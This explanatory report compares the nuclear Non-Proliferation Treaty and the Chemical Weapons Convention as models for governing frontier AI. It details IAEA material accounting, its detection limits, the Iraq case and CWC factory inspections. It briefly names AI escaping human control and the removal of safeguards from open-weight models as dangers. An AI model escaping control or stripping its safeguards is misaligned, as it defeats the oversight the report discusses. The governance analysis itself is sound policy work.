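# Nuclear Non-Proliferation and the Chemical Weapons Convention as Models for Governing Dangerous AI

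## What are the two treaty regimes, and why are they proposed as models for AI?

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) are international agreements that restrict weapons of mass destruction while leaving most of the underlying technology in civilian hands. The NPT, in force since 1970, aims to stop nuclear weapons from spreading beyond the five states that already had them when it was written. The CWC, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for every member. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check compliance with the NPT, and those from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) do the same for the CWC. Since 2023, executives of leading AI companies have pointed to the IAEA when describing how governments might jointly oversee the most powerful AI systems, and researchers have also looked to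 the OPCW.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), has eleven articles. Governments signed it in London, Moscow and Washington on 1 July 1968, and it came into force on 5 March 1970. Article IX divides members into two classes by defining a "nuclear-weapon state" as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China qualify. Any other country that joins must do so as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built nuclear weapons since then.

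The five nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help other states make them. All other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and to accept IAEA safeguards (accounting, inspection and surveillance) on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. Article III does not require the five to accept safeguards, but it bars every member from exporting nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for processing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material will be under safeguards.

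Two other articles set out what the non-nuclear states get in return. Article IV affirms their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members that can help with it to do so. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and towards disarmament, but it sets no deadline for disarming.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. A member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. On 12 November 2026, Iran's Assembly of Experts, a body of senior clerics, urged the authorities to consider withdrawal, according to *伊朗专家会议呼吁审议退出《不扩散核武器条约》* (刁 and 沙达提, 2026), a report for China's Xinhua news agency.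 The members' 2026 review conference had already ended without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. The treaty's legal obligations still apply because the parties extended it indefinitely in 1995.

Governments founded the IAEA in 1957 to promote civilian nuclear energy and limit its military use, and the NPT later gave it the job of checking the non-nuclear states. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a set of case studies meant to inform AI agreements, describes how the agency's members run it. Its Board of Governors has 35 seats, of which 13 are reserved for countries with advanced nuclear technology. The full membership elects the other 22 for two-year terms, taking regional balance into account. If the Board concludes that a state has broken its commitments, it can report that state to the UN Security Council, which, unlike the agency, can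 impose sanctions or authorise force.

The IAEA reported that its staff carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field in 2024, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. By the middle of 2025, the agency had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states. These are not quite the same 191 states that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because India, Israel and Pakistan are outside the treaty but accept inspection at some of their sites. Of the states with safeguards agreements, 144 also had an Additional Protocol in force and 47 did not. This optional agreement gives inspectors more information and wider access so that they can look for undeclared activity.

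### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The CWC opened for signature on 13 January 1993 and came into force on 29 April 1997. NTI, a Washington non-profit that tracked the treaty's membership until April 2026, listed 193 ratifications. Israel has signed without ratifying, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has only one class of member. In the text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, each party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to help anyone else do so. Parties must also destroy any they already have. According to the OPCW's overview, *Chemical Weapons Convention*, that duty also covers the factories that made the weapons, which a state may sometimes convert instead, and munitions that one country abandoned on another's territory. Governments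 must pass laws that bind people and companies within their jurisdiction, since a private firm, like an army, could make a nerve agent.

Industry and medicine use many toxic chemicals, so the Chemical Weapons Convention's ban depends on what they are for. Under its general purpose criterion, a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. The treaty's three Schedules list the chemicals that companies must declare and inspectors must check, but the ban also covers toxic chemicals that are not on these lists.

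The OPCW has about 500 staff, according to UNEG, a network of UN evaluation offices. Its member states elect a 41-member Executive Council. The OPCW's designers modelled it on the IAEA, as Wasil and colleagues note. Any member that doubts another's compliance can demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site, which the other state has no right to refuse. On paper, this power goes further than most arms control agreements allow.

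The NPT lets the countries that had nuclear weapons at the start of 1967 keep them and requires its other members to go without, while the CWC bans chemical weapons for all its members. An AI agreement modelled on the NPT could leave the most advanced systems with whichever countries had built them by some cut-off date. One modelled on the CWC would require the United States and China to give up the prohibited kind of system on the same terms as everyone else.

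These two treaties attract more interest than some others because they provide for inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention also bans an entire class of weapon, but it has no formal inspection process. Wasil and colleagues recount that the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme despite the convention until defectors exposed it. They conclude that any AI agreement will probably have to be built on verification, because states may see so much strategic value in the technology.

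### How a frontier AI model is made

"Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Making one requires specialised chips, and very few firms can supply the best ones. Nvidia dominates their design, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates their production, and TSMC depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Developers install tens of thousands or more of these chips in data centres, where they draw as much electricity as a town.

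The developer also gathers data, mainly text, computer code and images, and splits it into small units called tokens. The model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, whose values are more or less random. During the training run, the chips use these parameters to predict the next token in a passage, measure the error, and adjust each parameter slightly to reduce it. They repeat this across trillions of tokens.

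Researchers measure the size of a run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. For the kind of network that underlies today's language models there is a common rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A model with 500 billion parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. (Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula then counts only that fraction.) "Compute" covers the processing power needed to train a model and later to operate it. The FLOP estimate is useful to a regulator because a developer can make it before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

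Developers then train the model further by rewarding it for completing tasks, such as writing a program that passes its tests, and for giving answers that human or automated graders prefer. The result is a file containing the final values of the parameters, which engineers call the weights. The training run may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but anyone who has the file can copy it for almost nothing.

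A company can deploy a model by keeping the weights on its own servers and selling access, which lets it monitor how customers use the model, refuse some requests and switch the model off. If it instead publishes the weights, making the model open-weight, anyone with adequate hardware can run it, modify it and remove its safeguards, and the company cannot recall it.

A dangerous capability is something an AI model can do that could cause mass harm, such as giving real help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out advanced cyberattacks or escaping human control. Evaluators test for these capabilities by giving the model tasks, such as breaking into a simulated computer network.

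AI has both peaceful and hostile uses, although nothing in the process of making a model is a weapon in the way that a warhead is. The same skill at finding flaws in software lets a defender repair a network and an attacker break into it. The nuclear and chemical treaties also deal with materials that have both kinds of use, which is why people look to them as precedents.

### The phrase "an IAEA for AI"

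People loosely compared AI with nuclear technology before anyone proposed an agency for it. In 2019, for example, Bill Gates described the two as rare technologies that were both promising and dangerous. Three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published the best-known version of the proposal, *Governance of superintelligence*, on 22 May 2023. They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for efforts to build superintelligence, by which they meant AI dramatically more capable than even human-level systems.

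The proposal would put any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, under an international authority. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, limit how widely developers deployed a model, and set security requirements. Altman and his co-authors thought that tracking compute and energy use might make this feasible. Companies could start by voluntarily adopting parts of the regime, and individual countries could follow. Firms and open-source projects below the threshold would continue to work without licences or audits. The agency would deal only with existential risk and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to national governments.

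The critical commentary *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis similarly called for an international institution to govern AI, with the IAEA as a guide. He was answering an interviewer who asked whether he worried about ending up like Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the making of the atomic bomb and later agonised over it. Hassabis did not explicitly accept the parallel.

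Altman raised the idea again on 19 February 2026 at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the fourth in a yearly series of international AI meetings. He said the world "may need something like the IAEA for international coordination of AI", according to an AFP report carried by Asharq Al-Awsat, *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation* (2026). He wanted such a body to be able to respond rapidly to changing circumstances. He was also forecasting that by 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could sit inside data centres than outside them, as Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reported.

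In his quoted remarks in New Delhi, he spoke of coordination, which is vaguer than the inspections and audits in the 2023 text. He warned in the same speech that centralising AI in one company or country "could lead to ruin". That warning fits poorly with the nuclear precedent as a whole, because the NPT was an agreement to keep a technology in few hands, but it is consistent with his proposal if he wanted to borrow only the agency.

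### Bargain, inspectorate or ban

People who invoke these treaties can have quite different things in mind, and an argument against one of them may leave the others standing.

Some people who cite the treaties as models mean the NPT's bargain, in which most states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in exchange for civilian technology and a promise of disarmament talks. In an AI version, the leading countries would share models, chips or their benefits with states that accepted limits and inspection. Wasil and colleagues list benefit-sharing among their lessons, since the IAEA and the OPCW both offer members help with peaceful applications. Under the NPT, resentment has built when one side thought the other had not kept its part of the bargain. After the 2026 review conference failed, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the nuclear powers that they were wrong to assume others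 would keep their non-proliferation promises while disarmament made no progress.

AI Frontiers objects mostly to this reading. Its commentary describes the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only while its members control something nobody else can get without them. On this account, enriched uranium and plutonium meet that condition but no ingredient of AI does, though advanced chips come closest. If that is right, the leading AI states have less to trade than the nuclear powers had.

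Others mean the inspectorate, which is what OpenAI described. An inspectorate does not require the NPT's division of states into two classes, since the IAEA existed for more than a decade before the NPT. But OpenAI's proposed agency would be much stronger than the IAEA. It could restrict deployment and set security levels, whereas the IAEA inspects, reports and then depends on the Security Council to act. OpenAI's proposal also omits the IAEA's other role, promoting the technology it inspects. So "something like an IAEA" may be a misleading description of a body that would be partly a licensing authority, and governments that accept the IAEA might not accept such a body.

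The third possibility is a ban, for which the CWC is the natural precedent. OpenAI's founders argued against a ban in 2023 because they thought stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. A commentary in AI Frontiers objects that AI is a general-purpose technology and "not a weapon at all". The CWC's drafters faced a similar problem, since most toxic chemicals are weapons only when someone intends to use them that way, so they made the prohibition depend on purpose. That approach would work fairly well for a person who wants a model's help with a nerve agent, but it wouldn't cover a developer with peaceful intentions who loses control of a system.

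## How do nuclear inspectors check that material is not diverted to weapons?

A government declares how much nuclear material it has and where it keeps it, and IAEA inspectors compare that declaration with their own counts and measurements. The method suits nuclear weapons because every one of them needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are both scarce and difficult to make. But in the largest plants nobody can measure plutonium precisely enough to notice that one bomb's worth is missing, and checking declared material will not reveal material that a government never declared.

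### How much material makes a bomb

Uranium from a mine contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share, typically to about 4% for power stations. The IAEA classes uranium at 20% or more as highly enriched and treats it as directly usable in a weapon. Plutonium, which hardly exists in nature, forms in uranium fuel inside a reactor. A reprocessing plant can dissolve the used fuel in acid and extract the plutonium, which some countries then mix with uranium to make fresh reactor fuel.

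The IAEA plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb. The IAEA's safeguards glossary sets this at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. These figures allow for the material a bomb-maker would lose in processing.

Inspectors also work to deadlines, which depend on how close the material is to a form usable in weapons. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) lists these deadlines.

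| Material | Significant quantity | Time to turn it into metal bomb parts | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or fresh highly enriched uranium | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from oxides and other compounds | One month |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched and natural uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

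The conversion times assume that the state has already built the workshops it needs, rehearsed the process and finished the rest of the bomb. They leave out the time to move the material and assemble the weapon. Even so, the one-month goal for separated plutonium is longer than the one to three weeks that a fully prepared state would need to make the parts. Inspectors who met the deadline for this most dangerous material could therefore still be too late to stop the state from making the parts.

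### From declaration to inspection

Each non-nuclear member of the NPT accepts inspection by signing a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. These agreements follow the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which makes accounting for nuclear material the main measure and uses seals and cameras to support it.

The government first sets up a national accounting system and sends the IAEA an initial report of its nuclear material. The accounts exclude mines and ore, and start once uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel. The government must also supply design information for each plant: its layout, its capacity, the route material takes through it and the operator's procedures for measuring that material. For a new plant, the government must supply this information before any nuclear material arrives. Inspectors can visit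 to check that the plant matches this information. The agency then uses the design to define "material balance areas", zones where it can measure everything that enters and leaves. A reprocessing plant might have three, covering the incoming fuel, the chemical process and the finished plutonium.

From then on the operator keeps a ledger. The government reports each month's changes within 30 days of the end of the month. After each physical stocktaking, normally once a year, the government also sends a list of every batch on hand.

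Inspectors compare the ledger with the reports and then check the material itself. At an ordinary power reactor this is mostly counting, because the fuel comes in assemblies that they can identify one by one. The count should match the records exactly, and a single missing assembly needs an explanation. But an operator could replace a real assembly with a dummy, or borrow material from another plant for the visit. Inspectors therefore also measure the neutrons or gamma rays the material gives off, and send small samples to the agency's laboratory near Vienna. Preparing, shipping and analysing a sample could take up to three months in the mid-1990s, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study for the US Congress.

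Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor material between visits. If they find the seal on a container intact, they know that nobody has opened it and do not have to measure the contents again. Cameras record movements around fuel ponds and storerooms.

The model agreement also protects the host country. A government can turn down individual inspectors and have its own officials accompany the others. Inspectors normally give at least 24 hours' notice before a routine visit to a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere. They may make some routine visits unannounced. On routine visits, they may go only to "strategic points" that the agency and the government have agreed on beforehand.

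Inspectors must also protect commercial secrets, which can matter a lot even to a government with no interest in a bomb. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) recounts how Brazil at first kept inspectors from examining equipment at its Resende enrichment plant in 2004. The inspectors arrived to find large parts of the plant behind walls and coverings. Brazil and the agency agreed on access later that year.

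### The material balance

Plants that handle plutonium as a liquid or a powder are harder to audit, because there are no separate items to count. Inspectors have to rely on weights, volumes and samples. For each area, they calculate a balance over the period between two stocktakings:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,950 kg and finds 520 kg at the closing stocktaking. Its material unaccounted for is 30 kg, or nearly four significant quantities. Someone may have taken it, but plutonium also sticks to the inside of pipes and goes out with the waste, and every measurement has some error. In some years the figure is negative, meaning the stocktaking found more plutonium than the records predicted.

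The IAEA's glossary lists the expected measurement error for each type of plant as a standard deviation, based on operating experience in the 1970s. The figures range from 0.2% for uranium enrichment to 1% for plutonium reprocessing. For a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, 1% is 80 kg, so an honest operator's records would be off by more than 80 kg, in either direction, in about one year in three.

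To use the balance as a test, the agency has to decide how much missing material should raise an alarm. In the 1970s its outside advisers recommended a 90–95% chance of detecting a real diversion, with false alarms less than 5% of the time. If the errors follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve), a 5% false alarm rate puts the alarm at 1.645 standard deviations, which is about 132 kg here. A diversion of exactly 132 kg would then trip the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to shrink the apparent loss as to enlarge it. For the alarm to go off 95% of the time, the loss has to exceed the alarm level by another 1.645 standard deviations:

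smallest reliably detectable loss ≈ (1.645 + 1.645) × 80 kg ≈ 3.3 × 80 kg = 264 kg

That is 33 significant quantities of 8 kg each. If a state diverted one of them, the alarm would go off about 6% of the time, barely more often than if it had diverted nothing.

A more sensitive alarm would not solve this. If the agency set the alarm at 8 kg, it would catch half of all 8 kg diversions, but it would also raise a false alarm in about 46% of the years in which nobody had taken anything. Kuperman and colleagues point out that operators who hear too many false alarms start to ignore them, or even switch off the detection system. Lyman, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued in 2005 that the agency should nevertheless accept more false alarms, as airport security did after the attacks of September 2001. That would help catch diversions of about a hundred kilograms at a plant of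 this size, but it would do almost nothing to catch the diversion of a single bomb's worth.

Marvin Miller, a nuclear researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the best-known version of this argument in a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington group. He examined Japan's planned plant at Rokkasho, which would reprocess 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. By Lyman's account, Miller calculated that a loss there would have to exceed 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities, before inspectors could be 95% confident that it was real. The Office of Technology Assessment later calculated 211 kg, or 26 significant quantities, for a plant of the same size. It assumed that used fuel contains 0.8% plutonium, whereas the 8,000 kg in the example above corresponds to 1%. By any of these figures, safeguards at large plutonium plants fell far short of the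 IAEA's own detection goals, which Miller thought were a reasonable standard.

The agency had already conceded much of this in practice. Through the mid-1980s, it held reprocessing plants to a looser target of 8 kg or 3.3% of the plutonium they handled in a year, whichever was larger. It left this target out of its revised safeguards criteria in 1991. Some observers saw the change as a move towards stricter standards, but Lyman suggests it could also have been a way to conceal how little conventional accounting could detect.

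### Can frequent measurement and cameras close the gap?

IAEA officials maintained that inspectors could safeguard large reprocessing plants, partly through more frequent measurement. Under "near-real-time accountancy", the operator estimates the plutonium in tanks and pipes every day or week while the plant is running. Less material passes through in a short period, so the error is smaller in kilograms. In the example, a month's throughput is about 667 kg, the 1% error is 6.7 kg, and the smallest reliably detectable loss falls to about 22 kg. This is a large improvement, but 22 kg is still enough for nearly three bombs. The Office of Technology Assessment cites studies that reached similar figures, between 15 and 30 kg.

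The gain is greatest against a state that takes a lot of material at once. Against a state that takes a little each month, the gain depends on whether measurement errors cancel out over time. Some do not, because an instrument that reads slightly high will keep reading high. The agency's own experts acknowledged that such biases in measuring plutonium solutions were about ten times the target level. A full stocktaking would correct the estimates, but Kuperman and colleagues note that one takes about a week at a large plant, so an operator could hardly do it every week.

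A thief would have to get past physical barriers and surveillance as well as the material accounts. Just after the used fuel dissolves, the liquid is intensely radioactive and contains only about 2 g of plutonium per litre. To take 8 kg at that stage, a thief would have to draw off some 4,000 litres through shielded pipes and replace it with similar liquid already stripped of plutonium, without the cameras or process monitors recording anything odd. Near the end of the process, the same 8 kg would fit in 30 to 40 litres, but operators guard the finished product more heavily. For this reason, the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that critics who look only at measurement precision underestimate the system as a whole.

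It also found that nobody could say by how much. A large reprocessing plant has more than 1,000 openings in its radiation shielding for pipes and cables, and IAEA experts admitted that they could never completely rule out hidden features in the design. Cameras also cannot see what is flowing through the pipes, pumps and valves. Surveillance can make diversion riskier, but it does not measure how much plutonium is there. If a camera fails, or if inspectors lose access altogether, as they did in Iran when the agency halted verification at the start of the June 2025 attacks (IAEA, 2025), surveillance cannot fill the gap in its record, and inspectors have to measure the material again, with all the errors that measurement brings.

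So Miller's figure is best read as a limit on what the accounts can prove. It does not mean that a government could take 33 bombs' worth of material from a watched plant and expect no one to notice. But the agency cannot quantify how much protection the watching adds, and the record at real plants gives some reason for caution.

The amount of plutonium unaccounted for at a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, had grown to about 69 kg by 1994, according to Lyman. The operator thought that plutonium powder had settled inside its equipment. Its instrument for measuring the powder in place gave readings that were uncertain by about 15%, too much to rule out the loss of a significant quantity. The IAEA wanted the equipment cut open, but the operator refused until the Nuclear Control Institute made the dispute public. After spending $100 million on cleaning out old equipment and installing new equipment,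 the operator reported in 1996 that less than 10 kg was still unaccounted for. Most of the plutonium had apparently been in the plant all along, but inspectors could not confirm this for years.

A more serious lapse occurred at Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant, where a pipe leaked liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium, which pooled inside the plant. The leak showed up in the accounts before any safety instrument detected it, but only after eight months. The plant was under European safeguards, which had the same one-month detection goal as the IAEA's, and in 2001 the operator and European officials had described its near-real-time accountancy as "fully operational". Nobody was trying to hide the leak, whereas a government diverting plutonium would also be falsifying its records.

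Cost limits what inspectors can do. The Office of Technology Assessment reported in 1995 that the Thorp and Rokkasho reprocessing plants would each need roughly 45 inspectors, when the IAEA had about 200 inspectors and assistants worldwide.

### What Iraq hid

All these methods apply to plants that inspectors know about. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, traditional safeguards were meant to detect only one route to a bomb, diversion from declared sites. A state could also build secret plants and leave them out of the accounts.

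The IAEA's legal authority was somewhat broader than its practice. A comprehensive agreement gives the agency both the right and the duty to ensure that safeguards cover "all" nuclear material in peaceful use, whether or not the state has declared it. If the agency finds a government's information inadequate, it can request a "special inspection" at other locations, but it must first consult the government and get its consent. If the government refuses, the agency's Board can demand access but cannot enforce the demand. The agency also needs some idea of where to look, and routine inspections confined to agreed points gave it few clues.

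Governments had chosen this arrangement because they wanted inspections that would not hamper their nuclear industries. The model agreement limits the agency to requesting the minimum information it needs. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, many people also regarded secret weapons programmes by parties to the NPT as an abstract and distant threat. Member states had given the agency neither the political support nor the money to search for them.

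Iraq was a member of the NPT, and inspectors regularly checked its declared nuclear material. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered it to open its weapons programmes to inspection, and IAEA teams uncovered a very large secret effort to build a bomb. Some of the work had been done near the research facilities inspectors had been visiting. Iraq was trying to enrich uranium by several methods, including huge electromagnetic separators of a type the United States had used during the Second World War.

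Iraq had also experimented with plutonium. Its scientists separated just over 2 g from the fuel of a declared reactor, which Iraq did not have to report because the amount was so small and the work counted as civilian research. They then broke the safeguards agreement by secretly irradiating undeclared uranium in the same reactor and separating another 3 g. An accounting system designed to detect the loss of 8 kg would be unlikely to pick up 5 g. More precise measurement at the declared sites would not have exposed the enrichment programme either, because Iraq had not declared its secret plants. Miller's criticism and the lesson of Iraq therefore concern separate problems, and a remedy for one might not fix the other.

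### The Additional Protocol and the yearly evaluation

In 1993 the IAEA began a reform called Programme 93+2 to check that a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. The agency could take some of the necessary measures under its existing agreements, but others needed new legal powers. In 1997 its Board approved the model Additional Protocol to provide those powers.

Under a protocol, a state also declares its uranium mines, its fuel-cycle research and its exports of specialised equipment. It must declare exports of materials such as heavy water and very pure graphite, which certain reactors need to make plutonium. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Nuclear Safeguards* explains that inspectors also get short-notice access to suspect facilities, including those outside the agreed strategic points. The notice is usually 24 hours.

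On such visits they can take environmental samples, often by wiping a cloth across a wall, bench or ventilation duct. Nuclear work sheds microscopic particles that are very hard to clean away. By the mid-1990s, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, the best laboratory machines could analyse a particle about a thousandth of a millimetre wide that contained around a trillionth of a gram of material. If a plant says that it enriches uranium only to 4% and a wipe picks up particles enriched to 60%, the government has to explain the difference, which may have an innocent cause such as contamination on second-hand equipment. Inspectors need both samples and the material balance, because samples show what kind of work has taken place near the wiped surface and the balance tracks how much material is present.

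The IAEA combines the evidence to evaluate each state as a whole. Its analysts work out how the state could plausibly acquire one significant quantity of metal for a bomb. In an example from the IAEA's glossary, a state diverts used fuel from a declared store, secretly reprocesses it at a declared plant, and turns the plutonium into metal at a hidden site. Inspectors then plan their year's work to have a chance of detecting at least one of the steps.

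The analysts compare the state's declarations with inspection results, environmental samples and other governments' reports of exports to it. They also use published research, trade records and satellite images. The agency has no spies, but member states can pass on intelligence. A declaration may match the ledgers at every known plant but conflict with a shipment of equipment that has no obvious civilian use.

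If the IAEA finds no sign of diversion or undeclared work, it can draw what it calls the "broader conclusion" that all of a country's nuclear material remains in peaceful activities. It does this only for states that have both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, and first did so in 1999. For 2024, it reached the broader conclusion for 75 of the 137 states that had both. For another 61, it could vouch only for the material they had declared. Even with a protocol in force, inspectors can take years to be satisfied that a state is hiding nothing.

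Once the agency has drawn the broader conclusion about a country, it may inspect some of that country's declared plants less intensively. The reasoning is that diverted material is of little use without a secret plant to process it, and the agency now has reason to think that no such plant exists. Kuperman and colleagues object that this assumes inspectors can find every secret plant and that nobody will send the material to a second country for processing. Lyman reports that by 2005 the IAEA's own director of safeguards had conceded that the protocol's powers could not ensure that inspectors would discover all undeclared activity. In 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment judged that looking for hidden plants probably mattered more than small improvements in accounting at the known ones. But it also warned that if safeguards at the known plants became too weak, states would find it more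 attractive to take material from them.

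## How does the Chemical Weapons Convention police an ordinary industry?

Chemical weapons have no scarce ingredient like plutonium for inspectors to count. Companies make thousands of tonnes of some chemicals that armies have used as weapons, because those chemicals are also used for plastics, pesticides and clean water. The CWC therefore bans making or keeping any chemical for use as a weapon. Its inspectors visit a small sample of the factories that would be most useful to a cheating government, and most of these visits last no more than a day. A government that seriously suspects another of cheating can request a much more intrusive inspection, but none has ever done so.

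### A ban on purposes

Article II of the Convention defines a toxic chemical as one whose chemical action on life processes can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals, regardless of where it came from or how it was made. Under the general purpose criterion, such a chemical is a chemical weapon unless its purpose, type and quantity are all legitimate. The criterion also applies to precursors, the chemicals used to make toxic chemicals. Munitions designed to release toxic chemicals count as chemical weapons too, even when they are empty.

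The permitted purposes are broad. They include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. Armed forces may also use toxic chemicals for purposes that don't rely on their toxicity as a method of warfare, so an army can keep poisonous rocket fuel.

Under the rule, a waterworks may hold tonnes of chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but the same chlorine in an artillery shell is a chemical weapon. Quantity matters because inspectors cannot see intentions. A defence laboratory can plausibly claim to need a few grams of nerve agent to test gas masks, but not a few tonnes.

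A list of banned substances would have been simpler to enforce, but it would have either crippled legitimate industry by including chlorine or left chlorine legal as a weapon, along with anything a military chemist invented later.

The second problem has come up in practice. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a nerve agent from the Novichok family, which was not on any of the three Schedules. The attack still breached the Convention, and members then added Novichok agents to Schedule 1, a change the OPCW dates to 7 June 2020.

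A similar case arose in February 2026, when five European governments announced that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, a frog toxin that is also unlisted. In OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), the Director-General recounts telling them that the ban covers any use of a toxic chemical to kill or harm people through its toxicity, whether the chemical came from an animal or a laboratory.

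The criterion is hardest to apply to law enforcement. Police may use tear gas against rioters, but soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare. Some governments might also have wanted to use stronger drugs that act on the brain, such as fentanyl, but in 2021 the members decided that spraying these as an aerosol was not legitimate law enforcement. Members must declare their riot control agents but need not accept regular inspections of them. The OPCW therefore cannot verify that these agents are used only for policing, as its Director-General acknowledged in the *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025).

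### The Schedules and the rest of the industry

Inspectors could not visit every place that holds a toxic chemical, so the Convention focuses their work through its Schedules, which group chemicals by how dangerous they are, balanced against how much industry needs them. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Chemicals* lists the criteria.

Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use, including nerve agents that armies have stockpiled. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry may make on a large scale, including some that armies once used as weapons. A chemical can therefore be very poisonous and still receive fairly light oversight if many factories depend on it.

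A further category, "other chemical production facilities", covers plants that make large amounts of organic (carbon-based) chemicals not on any Schedule. Inspectors visit them because a government might be able to use their equipment to make weapons. The declaration threshold is lower for organic chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements found in many past chemical weapons. Sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt.

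The thresholds below come from the treaty's verification annex, which the Federation of American Scientists and the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site both reproduce as *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. The inspection counts come from the OPCW.

| Category | Yearly amount a site must declare | Yearly amount that allows inspection | Minimum notice | Longest visit | Inspections in 2025 |
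|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Almost any production | Any declared facility | 24 hours | No limit | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Over 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Over 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Over 30 tonnes | Over 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours | 10 |
| Other chemical production facilities | Over 200 tonnes of organic chemicals in total, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Over 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours | 130 |

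For Schedule 2 chemicals, the amounts include what a plant produces, processes or consumes. For Schedule 3 chemicals, only production counts, so a factory that buys one and uses it up does not have to declare it.

### One plant, from declaration to report

Suppose a factory makes 5,000 tonnes of phosgene a year and uses it to make plastics. Phosgene was used as a poison gas in the First World War and is now a Schedule 3 chemical. Because the factory makes more than 30 tonnes a year, its owner must report to the national authority, the government office that deals with the OPCW in The Hague. Each year the authority sends the OPCW one declaration for the year just ended and another for the year ahead.

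The declaration gives the site's address and owner, its main activities and the purpose of the phosgene. The treaty requires only a range for the amount produced, in this case 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, according to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the rules.

Because the factory produces more than 200 tonnes, it can also be inspected. The OPCW selects Schedule 3 sites at random, weighting the selection for geographical balance and for what it knows about each site. If the factory is selected, the OPCW gives the government at least five days' notice, and the government telephones the company. The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), a guide for British firms, describes what happens next.

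Two to four inspectors usually visit a site. Officials meet them at the airport, read their mandate and check their equipment against an approved list. At the factory, managers brief them for up to three hours. The inspectors need this briefing because companies do not declare their manufacturing processes and the team arrives knowing little about the site. They then agree a plan with the company and walk round the factory.

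Inspectors concentrate on the plant that makes the phosgene, but they typically also ask to see control rooms, laboratories, waste treatment, warehouses and disused buildings, and may ask to visit the first-aid room and the fire station. According to the British guide, some companies should expect questions about special safety features, gas detectors and air filters, presumably because precautions far beyond what the declared product needs could indicate something more dangerous. Inspectors may watch the staff run equipment but may not run it themselves.

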